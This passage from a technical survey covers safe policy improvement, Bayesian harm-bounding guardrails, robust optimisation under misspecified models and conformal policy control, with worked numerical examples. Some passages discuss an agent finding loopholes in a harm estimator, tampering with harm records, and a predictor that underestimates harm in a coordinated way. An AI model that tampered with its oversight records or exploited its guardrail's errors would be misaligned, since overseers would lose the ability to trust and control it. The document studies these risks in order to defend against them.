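In random MDPs with 50 states, the fitted model and the reward penalty did better on average than SPIBB when the baseline was poor, because SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline was nearly optimal, only SPIBB and its variant were safe in the worst 1% of runs. A neural-network version of SPIBB also improved on the baseline in a simulated helicopter task, where ordinary deep reinforcement learning made the policy much worse.

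### Softer limits and moving baselines

SPIBB's cut-off treats nine examples very differently from ten. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead limits how far the policy may move from the baseline according to the model's uncertainty in each state. The planner can take some risk on actions with little data while keeping a formal guarantee, and the method did significantly better than earlier ones in the paper's tests.

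Other methods accept or reject a whole policy. *SNPL* (2025) estimates lower bounds on each candidate's effect on a set of safety measures, picks the best candidate whose bounds are all above zero, and returns the baseline if none passes. Using the same data to choose a candidate and estimate its bounds would normally make the bounds unreliable, as with the optimizer's curse, so the method adds random noise to the selection and corrects the bounds. A single poorly understood state can still make these methods reject a policy that would be an improvement everywhere else. SPIBB avoids this by deciding state by state.

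A program that can keep collecting data can also update its baseline. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) treat the current policy as the baseline and restrict each update to a neighbourhood of it. They prove that, in their framework, the policy then improves steadily and converges. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or exceeded strong existing methods.

### Bounding the probability of harm

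A planner can also let another program choose the actions and step in only to block dangerous ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies guardrails that estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and reject the action if the estimate exceeds a limit C. Harm is any event that the designers want to prevent, and each model θ assigns it a probability h(θ).

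The true probability h(θ*) is unknown, so they bound it by the highest probability among plausible models. Their set S_α starts with the most probable model and adds others in order. It stops at the first model that holds less than a share α of the total probability up to and including itself. If α < δp(θ*), where p(θ*) is the prior probability of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

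h(θ*) ≤ max over θ in S_α of h(θ)

at every step and for every action. The proof uses the same fact as Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, that the posterior probability of the truth rarely falls far below its prior. The data can come from an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns.

A second rule picks the model with the highest product p(θ | D)h(θ) and uses that model's harm probability as the bound. The bound holds once there is enough data, but only if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

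Suppose the three models in the table give an action harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5, and C is 0.1. The rules then give:

| Rule | Estimated harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.062 | Allow |
| Highest in S_α, α = 0.2 | 0.02 | Allow |
| Highest in S_α, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | Reject |
| Model with the highest product | 0.50 | Reject |

At α = 0.2, the set leaves out θ3, so the rule meant to be cautious gives a lower estimate than the average. The rule is cautious only if α is small. The theorem requires α to be smaller than the prior probability of the true model, and nobody knows which model that is.

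### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, each 0 or 1, and its mean reward is the number of features it shares with a hidden list. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists and updates them after each reward. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Harm is therefore most likely on the arms with the highest mean reward, as when profit conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

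Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, the results were:

- With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward.
- With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent.
- With α in between, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
- The highest-product rule was about as conservative as a very small α, although the data broke its assumptions.

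The theorem applies with 95% confidence only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end of the range. For larger α, the estimate still exceeded the true probability more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions that exploded half the time, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

The worst-case guardrail therefore had no clear advantage over the average in this test. But the hidden lists came from the same distribution as the agent's prior, which favours averaging. A designer who distrusts the prior has more reason to use the bound.

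The limit C also has to be chosen carefully, because it limits the risk of each action rather than the total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions at C = 0.1, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Keeping the total risk of 25 actions below 5% requires a C of about 0.002.

### Rejecting too much

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple models may fit any amount of data and still predict that a harmless action is harmful. The guardrail makes this worse because it blocks the action, so the agent never gets the evidence that would discredit these models. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's agent. Each demonstration would lower the probability of models that predicted harm from it.

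They also ask how to correct for errors in the estimate, since an agent might learn to find loopholes in it. The optimizer's curse creates a similar risk even if the agent doesn't look for loopholes.

Cautious estimates may help against one kind of loophole, tampering with the record of harm. One model might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. The two make the same predictions while the recording works, so the data can't distinguish them. A small enough α keeps both in the set. If the first model counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence for the second model.

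### Guardrails since 2024

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail for AI systems whose safety rules are written in ordinary language. The guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed output violates at least one of several plausible readings of a rule. This protects against choosing the wrong reading, but it can add to the over-rejection problem. If an output had an independent 2% chance of violating each of ten readings, its chance of violating at least one would be about 18%.

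The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), if the system answers with the log-odds if it abstains. If abstaining carries a 1% risk and answering a 2% risk, the difference is about 0.70. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the system withholds its answer, which can trigger a safe fallback policy. A harm that is likely whatever the system does therefore doesn't block an answer by itself. Similarly, uncertainty about a state doesn't block an improvement on a baseline policy if the state affects both policies equally.

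The paper also addresses loopholes in the estimator by considering a predictor trained to approximate the posterior without being rewarded for the consequences of its answers. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce one, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are. The result doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computation, and it measures harm by the posterior, not by the true model.

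Abstaining is usually a safe fallback for a program that answers questions. A program driving a car through a junction can't just stop acting, so its designers have to provide a fallback that works from any situation where the guardrail might intervene.

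## When the posterior leaves out the truth

All the rules so far score a plan only under models with a positive posterior probability. Under Bayes' rule, a model with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, whatever the data. Cohen and Hutter's theorems about the mentor also require the true model to have a positive prior probability. A family of models is misspecified if none of its members matches the process that produces the data. Robustness over the posterior then protects the planner against the dangers those models predict, which may not be the ones it faces.

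### How more data can make the plan worse

In the Chain problem, the planner's model used the same success probability p for action 1 in all five states. Suppose action 1 succeeds with probability 0.75 in the first four states and 0.25 in the last, and a tenth of the recorded trials come from the last state. The overall success rate in the records is then 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. Always choosing action 1 actually earns about 0.97 per step, while action 2 earns a known 1.60.

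The planner applies the maximin rule to the central 95% credible region for p. If the records match the overall rate exactly, the results are:

| Trials | Region for p | Lowest value of action 1 in the region | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 to 0.89 | 1.28 | Action 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 2.0 | Action 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.697 to 0.703 | 2.25 | Action 1 |

The planner is uncertain after ten trials and picks the better policy, but after 1,000 trials it picks the worse one and relies on a lower bound that is twice the true value. The region narrows roughly as 1/√n with n trials, whether or not a single p describes all the states.

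Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021) prove in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* that, under regularity conditions, such a posterior concentrates on the members of the family with the smallest relative entropy from the true distribution. Here that member is p = 0.70, which is wrong in every state.

### Three different faults

A posterior can go wrong in three ways, which respond differently to data:

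- Bad prior: the true model is on the list, but its prior probability is too low. Data repair this fault. If the truth starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and each observation is twice as probable under it as under its rival, ten observations bring the odds to about even.
- Wrong likelihood: the planner misjudges how probable the data would be under each hypothesis. Assuming one success rate for all five states is an example. Treating 100 copies of one record as 100 independent trials is another. More data of the same kind increase the planner's confidence without correcting the mistake.
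- Missing hypothesis: the list has no entry for what is really happening. In the Lavaland experiment, the classifier had no label for lava. In the table of three plans and three models, the truth might be a fourth model under which plan B is worth −50. Evidence can only move probability between the three models on the list.

The last two faults overlap, because a planner could repair the Chain example by adding models with a separate rate for the last state. But a likelihood can be wrong even when every relevant hypothesis is on the list, as with the copied records. Simeone makes a related distinction between changes in how often each state occurs and changes in how observations depend on the state, and gives each kind of change its own set of plausible distributions.

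### What learning removes and what it leaves

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure how much a plan's expected cost depends on the posterior and on the likelihood. They let an opponent change both:

V(r, s) = max over q of E_q[ max over Q of E_Q[cost] ].

Here q is a distribution over models within distance r of the posterior. For each model θ, Q is a distribution of outcomes within distance s of the one that θ predicts. With relative entropy as the distance and small r and s,

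V(r, s) ≈ average cost + √r × S_post + √s × S_like,

where

S_post = √2 × (standard deviation across models of the expected cost),

S_like = √2 × (average over models of the standard deviation of cost within each model).

Posterior sensitivity, S_post, vanishes when the posterior concentrates on one model, because no variation across models remains. Likelihood sensitivity, S_like, generally remains, because outcomes still vary within that model and the opponent can still change the distribution of those outcomes.

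In their example, a seller sets a price x and expects to sell a + bx units, with a and b unknown. The posterior means of a and b are 5 and −0.5, so expected revenue is 5x − 0.5x², which peaks at 12.50 when the price is 5. Demand also varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3, so the likelihood sensitivity is √2 × 3x, or 21.2 at a price of 5. If learning cuts the posterior variances of a and b to a quarter of their current values, the posterior sensitivity halves, and it reaches zero once the seller knows both, but the likelihood sensitivity stays at 21.2. Lowering the price to 4 would reduce the likelihood sensitivity to 17.0 and lower expected revenue by 0.50.

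*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for worst-case sets built by distorting a posterior. These sets shrink as the posterior concentrates, so the paper adds a separate worst case, based on relative entropy, to account for misspecification.

Likelihood sensitivity is a local measure and can miss a large error. It is zero for a model that predicts the same cost every time, even if that prediction is wrong, because the opponent can only reweight outcomes that have nonzero probability under the model.

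### A set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis addresses a bad prior by replacing it with a set of priors, usually written Γ. A Γ-minimax planner chooses the decision rule that minimises the highest average loss across the priors in Γ. This is ordinary Bayesian planning when Γ contains a single prior and Wald's minimax rule when it contains every possible prior. A planner that already has the data can instead update each prior and maximise the lowest posterior average utility, which is the version used here.

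A common choice of Γ contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − c to a base prior and weight c to any other prior. Suppose the base prior gives the three models in the table equal weight and c is 0.2. The worst case puts all the added weight on θ3. The evidence favours θ1, θ2 and θ3 in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, so the posterior becomes 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16. The averages are then 1.3 for plan A, 5.3 for B and 1.8 for C, and the planner chooses B. It switches to C, the maximin choice, only when c exceeds 0.7.

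The planner has to choose c and solve a harder problem, and it gets no protection against the other two faults. In the Chain problem, the priors Beta(1, 1) and Beta(10, 10) led to different policies after ten trials. After 700 successes in 1,000 trials, their posterior means are 0.700 and 0.696, and both planners wrongly choose action 1.

### A worst case around each model

Bayesian distributionally robust optimisation, the method of Shapiro and colleagues, addresses a wrong likelihood. It keeps the posterior but distrusts each model's predictions:

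minimise over x: E_θ[ max over Q with KL(Q‖P_θ) ≤ s of E_Q[cost(x)] ],

where x is the decision, P_θ is the distribution of outcomes under θ, and E_θ averages over the posterior. This is V(0, s) in the earlier notation. With s = 0, it is planning for the posterior average. The inner maximum is the entropic value at risk again, written for costs and applied to the outcomes within one model instead of to averages across models.

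Shapiro and colleagues tested the method on a shop that orders stock before it knows demand. Each unsold unit costs 3 and each missing unit costs 8. True demand followed a normal distribution cut off at zero, but the planner assumed an exponential one. The table shows results over 200 datasets of 20 observations each:

| How the planner chose the set | Average s | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
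|---|---|---|---|
| No set (posterior average) | 0 | 32.2 | 28.9 |
| Just large enough to allow the decision that fits the data best | 0.03 | 33.2 | 24.5 |
| Half the estimated distance to the truth | 0.17 | 36.2 | 22.0 |
| The estimated distance to the truth | 0.34 | 38.6 | 21.9 |
| True distribution known | – | 31.0 | 25.3 |

The smallest set reduced the spread considerably for an extra cost of 1.0. Doubling s from 0.17 to 0.34 added 2.4 to the average cost and barely changed the spread. A rival method that covers distributions near the raw data without assuming an exponential shape gave a better trade-off in this test. When demand really was exponential, Bayesian distributionally robust optimisation did better.

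In the Chain problem, the set around p = 0.70 needs a radius of about 0.43 to include the last state's success probability of 0.25. With a separate worst case in each state, action 1 is worth only about 0.65, so the planner correctly chooses action 2. But it would also choose action 2 if p really were 0.70 everywhere. Action 1 would then earn 2.28, and the planner would lose 0.68 per step however much data it collected.

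*Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) objects that the method averages worst cases instead of guarding against a single worst case, and that it needs a computationally intensive double average over models and outcomes. The alternative is to build one set of outcome distributions from the whole posterior. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, show that this set can also be centred in the wrong place. In their example, a fifth of the training data are outliers. The relative entropy from the posterior's average prediction is 0.38 for the true distribution and 0.18 for a wrong one with a higher mean. Any set wide enough to include the true distribution therefore includes the wrong one, and the planner has to guard against both.

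They change the centre and the distance. Their program repeatedly reweights the data at random and finds the model closest to each reweighted dataset, then uses the average prediction of these models as the centre of the set. It measures closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, over a chosen class of smooth functions. A few outliers have limited influence on this distance. In the example, the true distribution is now closer to the centre than the wrong distribution is (0.55 compared with 0.65).

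With high probability, the worst case in the set is at least as bad as the true expected cost if the radius is at least

C_n + min over θ of distance(P_θ, truth).

C_n is known and shrinks as 1/√n. The other term is the distance from the truth to the nearest model in the family. The planner doesn't know this distance, and more data don't reduce it. In stock-ordering tests, the robust method gave better combinations of average cost and variance than the competing methods when 10% or 20% of the training data were contaminated, but the standard Bayesian sets did better with clean data. The robust method also takes more computation.

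### Making the posterior narrow more slowly

Another remedy is to give the data less weight. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

p_η(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ)^η p(θ).

For an action that succeeds or fails, this multiplies both counts by η. In the Chain problem, setting η = 0.01 gives 1,000 trials the weight of ten. The posterior is again Beta(8, 4), the region runs from 0.39 to 0.89, and the planner correctly chooses action 2.

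If a logging fault had recorded each trial 100 times, η = 0.01 would correct for it exactly. When the assumption about the last state is wrong, tempering only delays the error. After 100,000 trials, which count as 1,000, the region runs from 0.67 to 0.73 and the planner chooses action 1. If the assumption had been right, the planner would have needed 100 times as much data with tempering before using the better policy.

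The planner also has to choose η. In 2012, Grünwald proposed a way to learn it from the data. Generalised Bayesian inference instead replaces the log-likelihood with another measure of fit, such as one less sensitive to outliers. Dellaporta and colleagues suggest this approach as another possible basis for their sets.

### Calibrating on held-out outcomes

Prinster and colleagues avoid relying on a model of the environment. Their method, conformal policy control, needs a safe policy whose average loss is known to be at most a tolerance α, and an optimised policy that nobody has tested. It combines the two by limiting how much more often the new policy may take an action than the safe one:

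π_β(a) ∝ min( π_new(a), β × π_safe(a) ).

Suppose the safe policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the optimised policy takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The combined policy is:

| β | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

In the first round, the program chooses β as follows:

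1. It runs the safe policy, records the loss in each case, and keeps some of these records out of training.
2. For each β, it reweights the held-out records to match the combined policy. At β = 1, a record of action 3 has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a record of action 1 has a weight of 0.5.
3. It adds one imaginary record with the largest possible loss, B, and the largest possible weight.
4. It raises β from its lowest value and stops before the weighted average loss exceeds α.

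The resulting policy satisfies

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × κ,

where κ measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one held-out record is replaced by another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and κ = 0.05, the bound is 0.145. The proof doesn't assume that the planner has the right model of the environment, but it does assume exact weights, which the program has to approximate in practice.

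The imaginary record sets a minimum amount of data. For α = 0.05 and B = 1, even the safe policy needs at least 19 held-out records, with no loss on any of them. At β = 1 in the example, the imaginary record has a weight of 2.5, so the program needs about 48. A tolerance of one in a thousand would require at least 999 records for the safe policy alone. The safe policy must also have some chance of taking each action that the new policy might take.

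Conformal policy control kept the share of unusable proposals near the chosen tolerance in a test that searched for protein-like sequences. Without it, the share quickly rose above 80%. Tolerances above 60% slightly improved the best results, probably because the program wasted fewer trials, but few safety applications could accept so much failure.

The guarantee covers the average risk over situations, so a policy with an average risk of 5% could carry a risk of 50% in a tenth of situations and none elsewhere. The guarantee also requires the mix of situations to stay the same. If the mix shifts, the user has to recalibrate, and Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such shifts. In the Chain problem, the policy itself changes how often the planner reaches the last state, so the planner would have to calibrate on whole runs instead of single steps.

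### Where to stop widening the set

A critic can object that widening the set has no natural stopping point, because if the true model may lie outside any list, a planner can always imagine a worse one. If we added one model for each plan in the table, under which that plan is worth −100, all three plans would tie under the maximin rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues found something similar in Brainard's problem, where allowing for any bias at all made doing nothing the only rule with the lowest worst-case risk. The radius that Dellaporta and colleagues need depends on an unknown distance, and Shapiro and colleagues regard the general choice between robust methods as an open question.

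One reply is to check the planner's calibration. If its 95% lower bounds hold in only 80% of held-out cases, its set of plausible models is too small, and if they hold in every one of thousands of cases, the set is probably too large. Simeone explains that calibration also helps with one-off decisions. If predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, choosing the action with the best predicted average does at least as well on average as any other policy that uses only those predictions. But calibrated predictions can still be uninformative. In the Chain problem, the fitted rate of 0.70 exactly matches the overall frequency in the records, so the planner has to check calibration separately for each state to see the error.

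Another reply is to have the user limit how much average performance to give up, and the planner then chooses the most robust plan within that limit. In the pricing example of Gotoh and colleagues, a seller willing to lose 4% of expected revenue could lower the price from 5 to 4. In the table, someone unwilling to give up more than 1 point of average value would stay with plan B, since C would give up 4.2. People can more easily say how much average performance they would give up than how far their model is from the truth. The limit does stop the widening, but it may allow too little protection.

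Testing can show which part of the model to widen. In the Chain problem, 100 of the 1,000 trials come from the last state. The fitted model predicts about 70 successes there, but only 25 occurred, a gap of almost ten standard deviations. If all the members of an ensemble assumed a single rate, they would share this error, so their disagreement wouldn't reveal it.

Once the planner has found the fault, it can estimate the last state's rate separately. Under a general bound given by Simeone, that rate is within √((2 ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) of the observed frequency with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.15, so the rate is at most 0.40. Even at 0.40, action 1 would earn only about 1.26 if the rate elsewhere is 0.75, so the planner returns to action 2. It does not need to widen the set for the other four states.

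The separate estimate needs its own data. Only one of the first ten trials comes from the last state, so the margin exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. If the records contain no trials from the last state, someone has to collect some before the planner can rely on its lower bound.
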